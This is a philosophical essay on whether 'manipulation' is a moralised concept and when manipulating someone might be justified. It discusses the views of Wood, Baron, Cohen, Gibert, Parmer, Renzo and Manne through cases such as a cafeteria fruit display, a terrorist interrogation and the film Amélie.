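Allen Wood prefers to use "manipulation" without building condemnation into its meaning. In a passage from his 2014 chapter *Coercion, Manipulation, Exploitation*, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia, he writes that moral argument should identify "objective facts about a situation" that give people good reasons to condemn or approve of something, rather than merely invoke their sentiments for or against it. He thinks words like "manipulation" are more useful in such arguments if they refer to those facts. Wood is recommending how to use the word, so he can admit that it usually sounds like a criticism. He and Manne disagree less than they seem to, because she is mainly describing how people talk.

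Wood's example of a moralised definition is "murder", defined as wrongful homicide. The encyclopedia calls such definitions "fully" moralised and reports that most philosophers share Wood's wish to avoid one for manipulation. It contrasts them with definitions that help explain manipulation's bad reputation by linking it to something people already have reason to dislike, such as deception. "Poison" is defined in this second way, as a substance that injures or kills living things that absorb it. The definition explains why the word sounds sinister, but it does not make it wrong to put down rat poison.

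For example, Wood's earlier paper *Exploitation* (1995) defines exploiting a person as making use of her or her capacities by taking advantage of a vulnerability. Wood separately explains that people regard this as typically wrong because they think it shameful to do and degrading to suffer. A reader could accept the definition and reject the explanation. Wood also argues that a society might be fundamentally just and still be pervasively exploitative, which would be contradictory if exploitation were unjust by definition.

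Noggle also defines manipulation separately from his reasons for condemning it. An observer who knew enough about Paul's intentions could tell that he was trying to make Peter angrier than Paul himself thought appropriate, without first deciding whether Paul was acting wrongly. The definition isn't free of values, since it relies on the idea of an appropriate amount of anger, but that standard doesn't settle whether Paul was wrong to provoke Peter.

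### Fruit at eye level

One of the encyclopedia's examples of a disputed nudge is a cafeteria manager who puts healthier food at eye level so that more customers will choose it. Suppose a customer, Ruth, objects that this is wrong because it is manipulation, and the manager denies that it is manipulation.

If "manipulation" means "wrongful influence", Ruth has to show that moving the fruit influences customers, which the manager admits, and that it is wrong to influence them this way. But the wrongness is what she set out to prove, and she has to prove it before she can use the word, so she can't use the word to prove it. If the manager replies that it can't be manipulation because there is nothing wrong with helping people to eat well, he too is assuming what they disagree about. Both can argue this way without mentioning what goes on in a customer's head.

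Ruth could avoid the circle by giving some other reason, for example that customers don't notice the arrangement and would resent it if they did. Her argument would then be respectable, but calling the arrangement "manipulation" would only state her conclusion without supporting it. Words that state conclusions can still be informative, as "murder" is when a jury convicts someone of it. But a prosecutor proves that a killing was wrongful by presenting facts, such as that the victim was asleep, and calling it murder doesn't add to the proof.

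Suppose Ruth and the manager adopt a neutral definition, on which manipulation is influence that people do not consciously notice. They could test whether the display manipulates anyone by asking customers at the till why they chose what they did. If fruit sales have doubled and hardly anyone mentions the shelf, Ruth has a strong case that it does. The manager can still ask what is wrong with that, since something has to go at eye level and nobody noticed when it was the cakes. Ruth would still have to explain why unnoticed influence is objectionable when the manager uses it to help people. According to the encyclopedia, a neutral definition leaves open why wrongful instances of manipulation are wrong.

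Defining a word neutrally is also risky when most people hear it as criticism. If the staff newsletter reports that the cafeteria manipulates its customers, few readers will know that Ruth and the manager have agreed to mean nothing bad by it. Ruth will have won people over without arguing that the display is bad. This could be harder to spot than the circular argument, because each step looks fine by itself: the display is manipulation as they defined it, and manipulation as most people understand it is bad.

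### "He manipulated her, and there was nothing wrong with it"

One way to test whether a word's meaning includes a moral judgment is to use the word while denying the judgment, and see whether the result is a contradiction. "He murdered her, and there was nothing wrong with it" is a contradiction if "murder" means wrongful killing. Anyone who said it seriously would seem not to know what "murder" means.

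Cohen describes a case that suits the same test for manipulation. Michael advises Rachel to stop looking for a job until the market improves and to take a master's degree in the meantime. He does so because the advice is excellent. He plans to do the same himself, but Rachel has a compulsive need to do the opposite of whatever he does, so he keeps his face and voice neutral to hide how keen he is on the idea. Cohen thinks that Michael is acting manipulatively, and most people would probably agree. But a sensible person could say that Michael manipulated Rachel and did nothing wrong. Someone else might reply that he should have told her his plans and let her cope with them. The two would be disagreeing about whether Michael acted wrongly, not about what "manipulated" means.

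People who write about manipulation also use the word without necessarily condemning what it describes. Aylsworth, in *Autonomy and Manipulation*, argues that calling persuasive advertising manipulative is not enough to condemn it, because manipulating people's desires can be justifiable if they accept it. One can dispute that, but it doesn't sound as odd as saying that some murders are fine. Greenspan observes that popular books often commend manipulation as a skill for managing people. Her own example is Tom Sawyer, who gets his friends to whitewash a fence for him and even pay him for the chance.

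The sentence about manipulation is still surprising, and a listener would expect an explanation, but a sentence can surprise people because of what they know about the world. Nobody thinks wrongness is part of the meaning of "went through her handbag", yet "He went through her handbag, and there was nothing wrong with it" is also surprising until we hear that she had collapsed and he was looking for her medicine.

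Another piece of evidence that the word "manipulation" contains an accusation, though an inconclusive one, is that people accused of it usually reject the word. They say "I wasn't manipulating you", and seldom "yes, I was, and why not?" But people also deny being drunk because of what others will conclude, even though "drunk" only means that someone has had too much alcohol.

"He manipulated her, and he was right to" sounds fairly natural, which counts against any definition on which manipulation is wrong on balance. It is compatible with Manne's weaker claim that manipulation always counts to some extent against an act. That claim conflicts with a stronger sentence, "he manipulated her, and there was nothing even to regret about it". People could say that about Michael without sounding confused, though it would be hard to believe about a father who spent a weekend making his daughter feel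 guilty. If the difficulty came from the meaning of "manipulated", the sentence should sound equally contradictory in both cases.

"He is manipulative, and there's nothing wrong with that" sounds much closer to a contradiction. Baron's account suggests why, since it defines a manipulative person as someone too ready to steer others, and being too ready to do something can't be perfectly all right. So "manipulativeness" may name a vice even if the verb "manipulate" doesn't imply wrongdoing. Philosophers who ask whether "the word" condemns may get different answers depending on whether they mean the verb or the adjective.

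It seems simpler to give up the fully moralised definition than to defend it against people who call manipulation harmless. A defender could say that they are using the word in inverted commas, to mean what others would call manipulation. People do talk like this, as when someone admits to having "stolen" a chip from a friend's plate. But the defender would have to say the same about Aylsworth's article and every book that recommends manipulation to managers.

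### Cohen's case that manipulation is not even typically bad

Most philosophers who avoid the moralised definition still think that manipulation is usually wrong, and Baron holds that there is a presumption against it. Cohen disagrees. In his 2025 book, he accepts that manipulation is often bad, but argues that it is not bad in itself and plays a central part in easing social life. The Stanford Encyclopedia quotes his claim that it is "not even typically bad" and reports that he thinks it seems bad only because the most extreme examples are.

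Cohen treats manipulation as a cluster concept, in which acts count as manipulation by resembling clear examples of it more or less closely, with no sharp boundary. A metaphor he calls "mechanification" holds the cluster together. To see an influence as manipulation is to see the influencer as operating the target like a mechanism. The metaphor fits better the more of certain features an influence has, and the more strongly it has them. These include an intention to influence the target mechanically, getting into her head, exploiting her psychological vulnerabilities, a lack of transparency, effects she does not want, and a departure from what people would expect in the situation.

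Felicia Ackerman had defended a simpler view of this kind in 1995. She held that "manipulative" has "combinatorial vagueness", meaning that nobody can say exactly which combinations of features are enough for the word to apply. "Bald" is vague in a different way, because nobody can say exactly how few hairs a bald man may have. Her list of features for "manipulative" includes deceptiveness, pressure, shrewdness, playing on nonrational impulses, inhibiting rational deliberation, and being unethical. No single feature is necessary or sufficient.

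Ackerman's list includes being unethical, so her view falls somewhere between Manne's and Wood's. An act's wrongness can help make it manipulative, but an act can also be manipulative without being wrong. This would explain why making Tonya feel guilty about a weekend away seems manipulative, while making her feel guilty about a seriously immoral plan may not. It also brings back a little of Ruth's difficulty, because if she argues that the fruit display is manipulative because it is unethical, she can't then argue that it is unethical because it is manipulative. Cohen's list doesn't include wrongness, so he can ask how often manipulation is wrong without circular reasoning.

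Cohen, in *How to Think about the Basic Moral Status of Manipulation*, argues that manipulation is not pro tanto wrong, since no single feature that makes acts wrong, such as deception, exploitation or disrespect for autonomy, is present in every case. This premise is not enough by itself, because every case might still have at least one of these features, just as every crime breaks some law but not all crimes break the same one. To rule this out, Cohen needs examples of manipulation that have no such feature at all.

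Cohen describes an ordinary morning with several examples of manipulation that might not be wrong. A parent gets his small daughter out of her pyjamas by telling her that if she can dress faster than he can, it will show that she is "truly a grown up". He then sends a colleague a slightly overdramatic account of why he will be late, so that she won't feel slighted, and gives his grouchy landlord a big smile on the stairs. The dressing race is a better example than the message to the colleague, because exaggerating is a mild form of deceit.

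Cohen also argues that manipulation is a "social lubricant" that helps people cooperate and understand each other where reasoning would fail or make things worse. He finds it implausible that something so indispensable should be bad in itself. But people can need something and still have reason to regret it. Surgeons have to cut people open, but they would rather prescribe a pill if it worked as well. So Cohen has to show that we would not prefer to get the same results without manipulation. That seems true of the dressing race, since few parents would think it better to argue with a small child about punctuality. It is less obviously true of the message to the colleague, who might have preferred the plain facts.

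How often manipulation is bad also depends on how much counts as manipulation. The parent in Cohen's example chooses his clothes to impress possible collaborators, and Cohen calls this manipulation. Later in the chapter, he says that dressing smartly for a job interview is not normally manipulative, though it may be under certain descriptions, and that people would call it "dressing appropriately". This suggests that people withhold the word "manipulation" when the influence is sensible and expected. If so, his account makes manipulation look harmless largely by including influence that most speakers would not call manipulation. Cohen can reply that they withhold the word only because they associate it with the worst cases. How people use the word won't settle this, because both sides can explain the same usage.

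### Doing without the word

In a 2022 passage quoted in the encyclopedia, Barnhill argues that people who work on practical moral problems can often avoid the dispute by leaving the definition of manipulation unsettled. She thinks it matters more that they identify which feature of an influence led people to call it manipulation, and ask whether that sort of influence is a problem. Sophie Gibert likewise argues that philosophers can answer important moral questions about manipulation without defining it.

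This would help Ruth. She might be annoyed because customers don't notice the arrangement, because nobody asked them, or because the manager earns more on fruit. A sign would deal with the first complaint and a vote with the second, and the third might turn out to be false. She and the manager can address each complaint without agreeing on what manipulation is.

The advice works only if people stop using the word. Cohen (2023), in *Are All Deceptions Manipulative or All Manipulations Deceptive?*, warns that people risk talking past each other when they have an unstated disagreement about what "manipulation" means. Naming the feature prevents this, but adding "and that's why it's manipulation" brings the problem back. Some people can't drop the word because it appears in a rule they have to apply. Many medical ethicists, for example, hold that a patient's consent is not valid if someone manipulated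 her into giving it, and a hospital that adopts this rule has to decide what counts as manipulation. Cass Sunstein, who proposes a legal right against some forms of manipulation, thinks an approximate definition is enough for that purpose.

### Why a word that condemns seems to need a guilty mind

Philosophers' views on whether the word condemns also affect what they say about intent. Someone who trips over a garden hose can kill a person by accident, but that isn't murder. "Kill" describes what happened, while calling it murder also accuses someone, which would be unfair if she had no idea what she was doing. If "manipulate" is more like "murder", philosophers have a reason to require a guilty mind for it too. This may explain why Noggle compares manipulators to liars, and why it sounds harsh to say that Joan manipulates her relatives with presents when she has never admitted her motive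 to herself.

Moore (2016), reviewing *Manipulation*, the 2014 collection that contains Wood's, Baron's and Manne's chapters, sorts the contributors into two camps. One follows Noggle, who on Moore's reading defines manipulation narrowly by the intent to mislead and regards it as always unethical. The other follows Baron, who defines it more broadly and judges it by the situation. Moore presents this grouping as his own inference, and Wood, whom he places with Noggle, doesn't fit it well. As Harrison (2015) explains in another review of the book, Wood defines manipulation by its effect on the target's freedom. It makes some of the target's options less attractive without removing them, and it does not require a manipulator. This is consistent with Wood's wish for a neutral word, since a word that doesn't imply blame can fairly be used where there is nobody to blame.

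Harrison objects that it matters whether an agent is involved. A barking dog that makes him cross the road may limit his freedom as much as a person who threatens him, but only the person could have wronged him. That is true, but Wood could agree and say that the dog and the person change his options in the same way, and that whether anyone wronged him is a further question. The objection succeeds only if words like "coercion" and "manipulation" are supposed to indicate who has been wronged, which Wood denies.

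The pressure to require a guilty mind doesn't prove that manipulation needs one, because an act can be wrong even when the person who did it has a good excuse, as when someone misses a friend's wedding because he misread the date. A philosopher could therefore hold that "manipulation" always implies some wrong and still say that Joan manipulates her relatives without being much to blame. Requiring an intention doesn't make a word condemn, either. Nobody can bluff at poker without meaning to, and there is nothing wrong with doing so. *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer* contains a similar argument about coercion, that attention to what the coercer does helps explain it without a moralised definition. Klenk's definition of manipulation is also neutral while including a mental requirement, since it depends on whether someone chose a method in order to reveal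 reasons.

Baron's formula is harder to classify because "reckless" has more than one meaning. If it has its Model Penal Code meaning, describing the manipulator's state of mind involves a moral judgement, even though the definition doesn't use the word "wrong". If it has the looser meaning, which covers anyone who disregards a risk he has noticed, the formula is neutral.

Quarrels about manipulation often confuse what someone did with whether she is to blame. Suppose Helen and her brother Mark talk one evening about selling the house, and she does not notice that he is panicking. The next day he tells her that she manipulated him. He may only be describing how he came to agree, but she hears an accusation and answers that she never meant to frighten him. They could agree about everything that happened that evening and still argue about the word. If Mark said instead that she had frightened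 him into agreeing, Helen could accept that without admitting fault, and they could talk about whether he still wants to sell.

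## When the presumption against manipulation gives way

In one version of an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Tonya is a terrorist and Irving works for the FBI. The authorities have captured Tonya but have not found the bomb she hid in the city, and she plans to stay silent until it explodes. Irving manipulates her into revealing where it is. Most people will think he did the right thing, but they may disagree about whether anything counted against manipulating her.

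Someone who holds that manipulation is always wrong on balance has to say that Irving should have let the bomb explode if he had no other way to find it. Kant notoriously took this line about lying, and few philosophers want to take it about manipulation. Others make one of two weaker claims: that manipulation is always pro tanto wrong, as Noggle holds in *Manipulative Actions*, or that it is only presumptively wrong. (Cohen rejects even the presumption.)

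The two weaker claims both allow Irving to go ahead, so the fact that he acted rightly can't decide between them. The test is whether he had a moral reason to prefer a method that wasn't manipulative. Suppose that Tonya is vain about her skill, and Irving could praise the bomb's design until she boasts about where she put it. He could instead tell her how many hospital patients nobody can move in time, which he thinks ought to trouble her and knows would make her talk just as quickly. He has a moral reason to talk about the patients if manipulation is always pro tanto wrong, but no moral reason to prefer either method if the presumption has given way. A fair comparison requires the methods to be equally fast and reliable, and it is best if his praise is sincere, because many people object to lying on separate grounds.

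Readers may disagree about what Irving should do, and a second case suggests why. Suppose a cleaner saw where Tonya hid the bomb but is too frightened of Tonya's friends to say. Irving makes the cleaner feel guilty until she tells him. The stakes are the same and he is surely right to do it, but he should have reassured her instead if that would have worked as well, and he owes her an apology afterwards. Hardly anyone would expect him to apologise to Tonya. The lives at stake seem to outweigh the objection to manipulating the cleaner without removing it, whereas Tonya's own conduct seems to remove the objection to manipulating her.

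Someone who thinks manipulation is always pro tanto wrong could reply that Tonya's evil intention is one more consideration that outweighs the wrong of manipulating her. But if Irving wronged her at all, it is strange that he owes her nothing afterwards.

### Baron's combined view

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Baron's 2014 paper defends the view that circumstances sometimes defeat the presumption against manipulating people, and that when they don't, manipulation is pro tanto wrong. An actor who makes an audience weep over a death that never happened seems to do nothing wrong. Neither does a footballer who feints left and runs right, even if he never looked for an honest way past the defender.

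Baron's own examples, which Dunstan quotes, are less clear. An estate agent scents a house with vanilla before a viewing so that buyers will feel at home, and Baron finds this "not morally objectionable at all". She says much the same about shops that play cheerful music to encourage spending. Dunstan replies that a sincere agent isn't manipulating anyone with the vanilla, because it helps buyers picture the house as a home, just as tidying it would. But Barnhill thought the smell of cookies could manipulate house buyers, and on Klenk's definition the vanilla would probably count too. So the example will persuade only people who already use "manipulation" broadly.

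Baron also describes a supervisor so arrogant that he dismisses every idea he doesn't believe is his own. His staff drop hints until he "thinks of" their proposal himself. To explain why this can be all right, she borrows a distinction from P. F. Strawson's essay *Freedom and Resentment*. We usually treat other people as participants in a relationship, whom we can argue with, resent or forgive. But we can also treat someone as a problem to manage, cure or avoid, as we might when they are having a breakdown. Strawson calls this the objective attitude. Baron thinks the supervisor deserves to be treated this way to a small degree because he is "deaf to reason".

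She doesn't think this allows his staff to manipulate him whenever they like. In the passage Dunstan quotes, she asks whether the goal is important enough, and the chance of convincing the person small enough, to justify manipulating him. She adds that manipulating such a person generally leaves a "moral residue" and is still something to avoid.

It is hard to say whether the supervisor's behaviour defeats the objection or only helps to outweigh it. A good test is to imagine that the staff could get the same result just as easily by sending the idea to the company's suggestion scheme. The alternative can't be honest argument, because if argument worked on him, he would not be deaf to reason and Baron's excuse would no longer apply. If the staff ought to use the scheme instead, something still counts against tricking him, and his behaviour only helps to outweigh the objection. Baron's remark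 that such manipulation is something to avoid suggests that she would agree, in which case the supervisor belongs with the cleaner and not with the footballer. Dunstan reads her more charitably, as leaving only regret that the man is so unreasonable. He compares this to throwing away a broken appliance when we would have preferred to recycle it.

### Whether something always counts against it

Dunstan thinks that manipulation always wrongs the target, however good the excuse. He objects that Baron's two conditions don't belong together. If the importance of the goal justifies the manipulation, we are weighing that importance against a wrong. If the supervisor isn't wronged because he won't listen to reason, the importance of the goal shouldn't matter. Dunstan's example is Mary, who believes that it is bad luck to pass someone on a narrow staircase. John has tried every argument without changing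 her mind, but he still shouldn't manipulate her out of the belief. If her superstition regularly kept him from doing his job, he might be justified, but only because his reasons outweighed the wrong to her.

Baron could answer this well with her earlier account of manipulativeness, on which people can go wrong about whether to influence someone or about how to do it. The fact that Mary won't listen to reason bears on how John might influence her, but it gives him no reason to do so, and since her habit does him no harm, he should leave her alone. The importance of the goal can therefore help settle whether her belief is any of his business, without his weighing it against a wrong.

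Dunstan's other objection to the supervisor example is more persuasive. Strawson was thinking mostly of people with severely reduced capacities, but the supervisor can follow an argument, and his vanity is a common failing. People are also quick to call someone unreasonable when they have merely failed to convince him, and Baron herself worries that anyone who hears about this exception will abuse it.

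However, Dunstan's treatment of people who really have lost the ability to reason is hard to accept. He says that someone who understands their condition can't manipulate them, because such a person can't intend to lead them away from standards of good thinking that no longer apply to them. Suppose a man gets a severely deluded neighbour to sign over her house by telling her that the voices she hears want her to do it. Most people would call that manipulation, and would think it worse because he knew about her condition.

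He treats surprise parties similarly. Marvin sends Kate to collect a parcel that doesn't exist, and she finds her friends and family waiting for her. Dunstan thinks this is not manipulation if Kate consented, at least tacitly, as people in many cultures do to such surprises, if the deception went no further than the surprise required, and if it ended with her learning the truth. These conditions are sensible, but they might equally explain why manipulating Kate was harmless. Dunstan compares her consent to a boxer's, but a boxer who agrees to a fight still gets punched. If no innocent case counts as manipulation, the claim that manipulation always wrongs someone holds only because of how Dunstan uses the word.

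### Gibert's challenge from shops, courts and games

Sophie Gibert thinks that nothing is wrong with manipulation as such. Gibert (2023), in *The Wrong of Wrongful Manipulation*, asks what makes manipulation wrong when the wrong isn't just a matter of its other bad effects. A common answer is that the manipulator makes the target's reasoning worse. Her argument against this answer uses people who do exactly that and, in her view, do nothing wrong. Parmer (2024), in *Manipulation in Work and Play*, goes through her cases:

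- A saleswoman shows a customer the suits first, so that he will pay more for the ties and sweaters he sees afterwards.
- A businesswoman plays on the ego of the man she is negotiating with.
- A lawyer picks a charismatic family man as an expert witness in order to win over the jury.
- A basketball player taunts her opponent for playing it safe, so that he will make risky, bad plays.
- A chess player picks her teeth to distract her opponent.

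Gibert sets up the cases so that nobody suffers serious harm or loses anything else he has a right to. If making someone's reasoning worse were wrong in itself, each case should contain at least a small wrong, and she finds none. An influencer does wrong the target when she infringes some other right, as when the businesswoman dredges up sensitive information about the man so that he will be too ashamed to bargain well. Gibert concludes that manipulation is wrong only when, and only because, it infringes one of the target's other rights against interference. She calls this the Reductive View.

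Parmer argues that manipulation is "wrong by default", which is close to presumptively wrong. He allows both exceptions, which outweigh an objection, and exemptions, which remove it. So he can agree with Gibert that the basketball player did nothing wrong, as long as something about basketball explains why. Dunstan could agree only if he denied that the taunt was manipulation.

Parmer first questions whether the cases are as innocent as Gibert thinks. Some writers on negotiation hold that the parties should never mislead each other or bluff. American judges can exclude relevant evidence if it is likely to mislead the jury. Referees penalise rugby players for faking injuries, and plenty of people think that taunting and diving are bad sportsmanship. These examples show that Gibert can't assume everyone agrees the cases are innocent, but they don't show that manipulating the targets wronged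 them. A judge who excludes misleading evidence may be protecting the verdict rather than the jurors, and a rule against faking injuries may exist because the game is worse without it.

Gibert's other examples include a negotiator who gets a hostage taker to surrender by exploiting his fragile masculinity. She points out that nobody owes the hostage taker an apology for this, which suggests that manipulating him was not wrong even by default. Parmer answers that nobody owes him an apology for arresting him either, yet it is still wrong by default to seize people and lock them up. The hostage taker has forfeited his claim against that treatment.

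Gibert asked why a wrongdoer should forfeit the right not to have his reasoning made worse, rather than some other right, and who gains permission to make it worse. Parmer replies that the same questions arise about arrest, and that a general theory of how to deal with wrongdoers should answer them in both cases. This reply seems fair, and it supports the earlier verdict on Tonya. But people usually forfeit such claims only as far as necessary. If the police could end a siege just as safely by talking honestly to the hostage taker, some people would say they should, even though he has no complaint if they don't try.

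### Whether players give up a right

The negotiators and the basketball player's opponent haven't done anything wrong, so Parmer needs a different explanation. He appeals to conventions that suspend ordinary moral rules for the sake of something the participants value. Punching people is wrong by default, but boxers may do it to each other in the ring. Double-dealing that would be despicable between friends is normal in Monopoly or Risk, and without such conventions players would miss out on the distinctive pleasures of these games.

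Courts may have a similar justification. Some defenders of adversarial trials argue that the court gets more evidence overall if lawyers may withhold evidence that damages their own case, because lawyers on both sides would investigate less if they had to disclose whatever they found. Parmer doesn't endorse this argument, but he uses it to show how a convention that permits sharp practice could serve a common good.

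Gibert anticipated this kind of reply. She argues that if negotiators gave up their right not to have their reasoning made worse, then any method of making it worse should be acceptable, including the use of shameful secrets. Since not every method is acceptable, they would have to give up the right only against methods that infringe none of their other rights. She finds it mysterious that merely sitting down to negotiate could have such a selective effect.

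Parmer answers that there is no mystery, because people can suspend one claim and keep others. If I let you into my house, you are not trespassing, but I can still complain if you break down a door. In the same way, the man whose secrets come out during a negotiation can complain that the woman violated his privacy, but not that she manipulated him. This convincingly answers the objection as Gibert states it. Parmer admits that someone still has to explain why joining a basketball game suspends one claim and not the others, but he doubts this will be harder than explaining why boxers may knock each other out and chess players may not.

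The appeal to conventions works less well for people who have not chosen to enter a contest. Jurors serve because a court summoned them. The two lawyers may have accepted that each will try to outmanoeuvre the other, but they can't waive the jurors' claims for them. Parmer says his reply about business negotiators also applies to salespeople, but a man who walks into a shop for a sweater probably doesn't think he has entered a contest. If showing him the suits first is completely harmless, that is more likely because the influence is slight or because he can easily walk out.

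### What Gibert has to explain

If Gibert is right, "you manipulated me" is never a complete complaint. Either it stands for another complaint, such as "you lied to me", or there is nothing to complain about. Parmer thinks Gibert owes us an explanation of why so many people mistake it for a complete complaint. Gibert might reply that they are using a convenient shorthand, and people do often become more specific when asked what they mean.

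Gibert has more trouble with particular cases. Molly and Sue are friends, and both would like to date Tom, who isn't tall. Molly tells Tom, truthfully, that Sue has only ever dated tall men, hoping he will conclude that Sue isn't interested. Gibert accepts that this could be wrong and explains it by saying that Tom has a right not to be misled. Parmer calls this explanation ad hoc, because Gibert has no general theory of which rights against interference people have. He also doubts that any such theory could forbid misleading people while permitting manipulation.

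The right not to be misled isn't quite as ad hoc as that, since most people would accept it for reasons unrelated to this debate. But poker players mislead each other constantly and nobody minds. So if people have this right, they must be able to give it up for the length of a game while keeping their other rights, which is what Gibert found mysterious.

Irving's original guilt trip is an even harder case for Gibert. He needn't lie to Tonya about her weekend away, threaten her or reveal anything private. If he wrongs her, Gibert has to find a right that he infringes, and a right not to have people play on your guilt sounds very much like part of a right not to be manipulated. The Stanford Encyclopedia makes the general point that Gibert's view needs every clearly wrongful case to violate some right, and that we need independent reasons to believe in those rights.

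### Renzo on agency turned against itself

Massimo Renzo, another critic of Gibert's view, places the wrong in manipulation itself. On his account, which the Stanford Encyclopedia quotes from a 2025 paper, manipulators intentionally interfere with people's efforts to respond to their reasons. The target may fail to do what she has reason to do, or she may do it for the wrong reason. The second possibility covers Tonya the terrorist, who has every reason to say where the bomb is but does the right thing for the wrong reason if she says it to show off.

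Renzo writes that "our practical agency is coopted by the manipulator and turned against itself". Irving could keep Tonya off a train by holding her arm, whatever she thought. If he makes her feel guilty instead, his plan depends on her thinking about what she owes him and deciding to stay. He is using the abilities she normally uses to run her own life to get what he wants. Renzo regards this as a special way of using a person as a means, which Kant prohibited. It may also explain why people who discover that someone manipulated them often feel foolish as well as angry, since they made the decision themselves.

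This account handles the guilt trip more easily than Gibert's, because it doesn't depend on a separate right. Games are harder for it, because the basketball player also turns her opponent's agency against him, using his pride to make him play badly. Renzo could borrow Parmer's conventions here. The opponent wants to win, but he also wants a contest in which each side tries to upset the other's judgement, so the taunt serves one of his own ends as well as hers. The customer in the clothes shop shares no such end with the saleswoman, so by this reasoning she wrongs him a little, and he would probably agree if he found out why she had started with the suits.

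### Conditions under which manipulation might be unobjectionable

The arguments suggest several conditions that might defeat or outweigh the objection to manipulating someone. None of them fits every case.

- A great deal is at stake, and no better method would work. This is why Irving may make the frightened cleaner feel guilty, though he still owes her an apology. But a campaigner who is convinced that the other party will ruin the country could use the same reasoning to manipulate every voter he meets.
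- The target has done something seriously wrong. The hostage taker has no complaint against the negotiator who plays on his insecurity. It is less clear that he has no complaint against a reporter who rings up and does the same thing to get an interview.
- The target is deaf to reason. The arrogant supervisor is a plausible example, but Mary is just as stubborn about the stairs, and John should leave her alone.
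- The target has consented, openly or tacitly. Kate would not have wanted Marvin to tell her about the party. Dunstan also imagines a mother who desperately wants to believe that her runaway daughter is safe, when the daughter has died. Her wish to be deceived doesn't make it obviously all right to deceive her, partly because nobody plans to tell her the truth later.
- The target has joined a contest in which such tactics are normal. This covers the taunted basketball player, but not the jurors who warm to a charming witness.
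- The influence is trivial. Few people would object to the scent of vanilla in a house for sale. But a friend who says that the beer has run out, so that he can have the last one, has also done something trivial, and Dunstan thinks that a small act of disrespect is still disrespect.
- The influence infringes none of the target's other rights. Gibert's chess player seems to meet this condition, and many people will agree that she does nothing worse than annoy her opponent. Irving's guilt trip about the weekend may meet it too, and it still seems that Tonya could complain.

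## Manipulation that is kindly meant or part of ordinary relationships

The heroine of the film *Amélie* secretly sets out to make other people happy. She steers two people into a love affair, and she convinces a widow that the husband who deserted her had wanted to come back before he died in an accident. She isn't trying to gain anything, and most of the people she manipulates seem to end up happier. In *On Leaving Well Enough Alone*, Manne still finds her creepy and thinks these people would have had a fair complaint against her if they had found out.

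If she made their lives better, it isn't obvious what they could complain about. Manne answers that she probably didn't. On what Manne calls the veto power view, nothing, including love and pleasure, benefits a person who isn't willing to have it. Willingness isn't enough by itself, since people can want to be miserable. It also differs from appetite. Someone saving a bowl of walnuts for guests may salivate at the sight of it without being willing to eat any.

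Suppose a man wants no love affair this year because he has a big project to finish. If his friends trick him into one, they may give him months of bliss, but on Manne's view they have done him no good. A person can also veto the method. A woman who is looking for love may still not want her friends to plan a dinner so that they can seat her next to a suitable stranger.

If Manne is right, manipulating unwilling people for their own good has no benefits to weigh against the objection to it, which seems too strong. Suppose a man is too proud to accept help with his debts, so his sister tricks him into taking the money by inventing a tax refund. He keeps his house and sleeps better, so she seems to have done him some good, though he may still be angry when he finds out.

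Manne thinks that people who reject her view will struggle to explain this anger. In her example, Frank steals a pair of earrings and gives them to Jane, who likes them. He has wronged the owner, but not Jane. Manne argues that if Amélie's targets had really benefited, they would, like Jane, have no complaint of their own. But the sister overrode her brother's wishes about his own life, and Frank did nothing like that to Jane. A surgeon who operates on a patient against her will wrongs her even if he saves her life. So we can accept that the results were good and still object to how they were brought about.

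### When someone would welcome a surprise

In a footnote, Manne explains how the veto power view can allow surprise parties, even though nobody can agree to a particular surprise in advance. Since some kind acts have to be covert, she thinks people may go ahead if they have good enough grounds to presume that the person would welcome the act. Kate's sister, who has watched Kate enjoy two surprise parties, has such grounds. A new colleague who knows only that most people like parties probably doesn't. Amélie hardly knew the people whose lives she arranged, so her behaviour was at best presumptuous, even where they would have been glad of it.

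This adds to the condition that the target has consented. Kate may never have agreed, in words or actions, but her sister can still know her well enough. The sister does have to ask whether Kate would welcome the method as well as the result. The widow in the film would surely like to believe that her husband loved her, but she may not want a stranger to deceive her into believing it. Dunstan's condition that a surprise should end with the truth helps, because Kate can then say what she thinks of it. The widow is comforted only as long as she never finds out, so Amélie can't check whether the deception was welcome.

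Martin and Strudler (2012), in *Much Ado About Truth*, describe a similar case. A soldier on her way home from Iraq asks a friend to bring her husband to the airport without telling him why, and the friend makes up a story to get him there. They argue that the friend doesn't violate the husband's autonomy, because the friend is reasonably acting for the husband's sake and isn't trying to correct a defect in him, and the husband shares in a good that depends on the deception. Amélie's matchmaking seems to fail the last condition, since couples can meet without anyone tricking them. Martin and Strudler acknowledge that even the trip to the airport would be hard to justify if the husband had strict principles about lying and would resent it.

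Manne allows manipulation as a last resort for people whose interests have "shriveled to a nub", for example in depression. This is a different sort of exception. A severely depressed man may not welcome anything, so his friends would have to argue that the emergency outweighs the objection to manipulating him.

### Keeping someone to her own decision

In another of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's examples, Tonya has freely decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back. Irving manipulates her into staying away, for instance by exaggerating how disappointed her friends would be if she returned. Since he is helping her carry out her own decision, it sounds odd to accuse him of undermining her autonomy.

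Someone who thinks manipulation is wrong only because it undermines autonomy could therefore say that Irving does nothing wrong. But it would surely have been better to remind Tonya why she left, or to sit up with her until the temptation passed, if either would have worked. The encyclopedia suggests that this could be because Irving interferes with Tonya's autonomy this evening, even though he strengthens it over the years ahead. There is then an objection to what he does, although the benefit outweighs it. This explanation won't satisfy people who think it is wrong to undermine someone's autonomy even to give her more of it later.

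Renzo's account faces a difficulty here too. He thinks manipulators use a person's agency for their own ends, but staying away from her abusive partner is Tonya's own end. He replies, in a passage the encyclopedia quotes, that if I manipulate you into achieving your own goal, I have made your achieving it my end, and "I am still imposing my end on you". Tonya should be free to decide whether and how to keep pursuing her goal. This is easier to see when less is at stake. If she had resolved to learn the cello and was about to give up, a friend who tricked her into practising would be interfering in a decision that was hers to make. Irving has a far better reason to interfere, but the decision is still Tonya's.

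Renzo's reply is less convincing if Tonya asked for help. Suppose that on the day she left, she told Irving to do whatever it took to stop her going back. Keeping her away is then part of her own plan. Greenspan mentions Ulysses, who has himself tied to the mast so that he can withstand the sirens, and imagines a crew that takes the opportunity to mutiny. Giving someone authority for one purpose doesn't give them authority for others. Tonya's request might cover a frightening reminder of what her partner did, but not talking her into moving in with Irving.

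If she made no such request, Irving has to guess what she would welcome, and it is unclear whether he should go by what she wanted when she left or what she wants now, as she looks for her coat. Her temptation may be like the appetite for walnuts, something she feels but isn't willing to act on, or she may have changed her mind, and the two can look alike from the outside. If her partner spent years making her doubt her own judgement, Irving has another reason to be careful, because manipulating her may add to the damage.

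### Sarah Buss on autonomy and courtship

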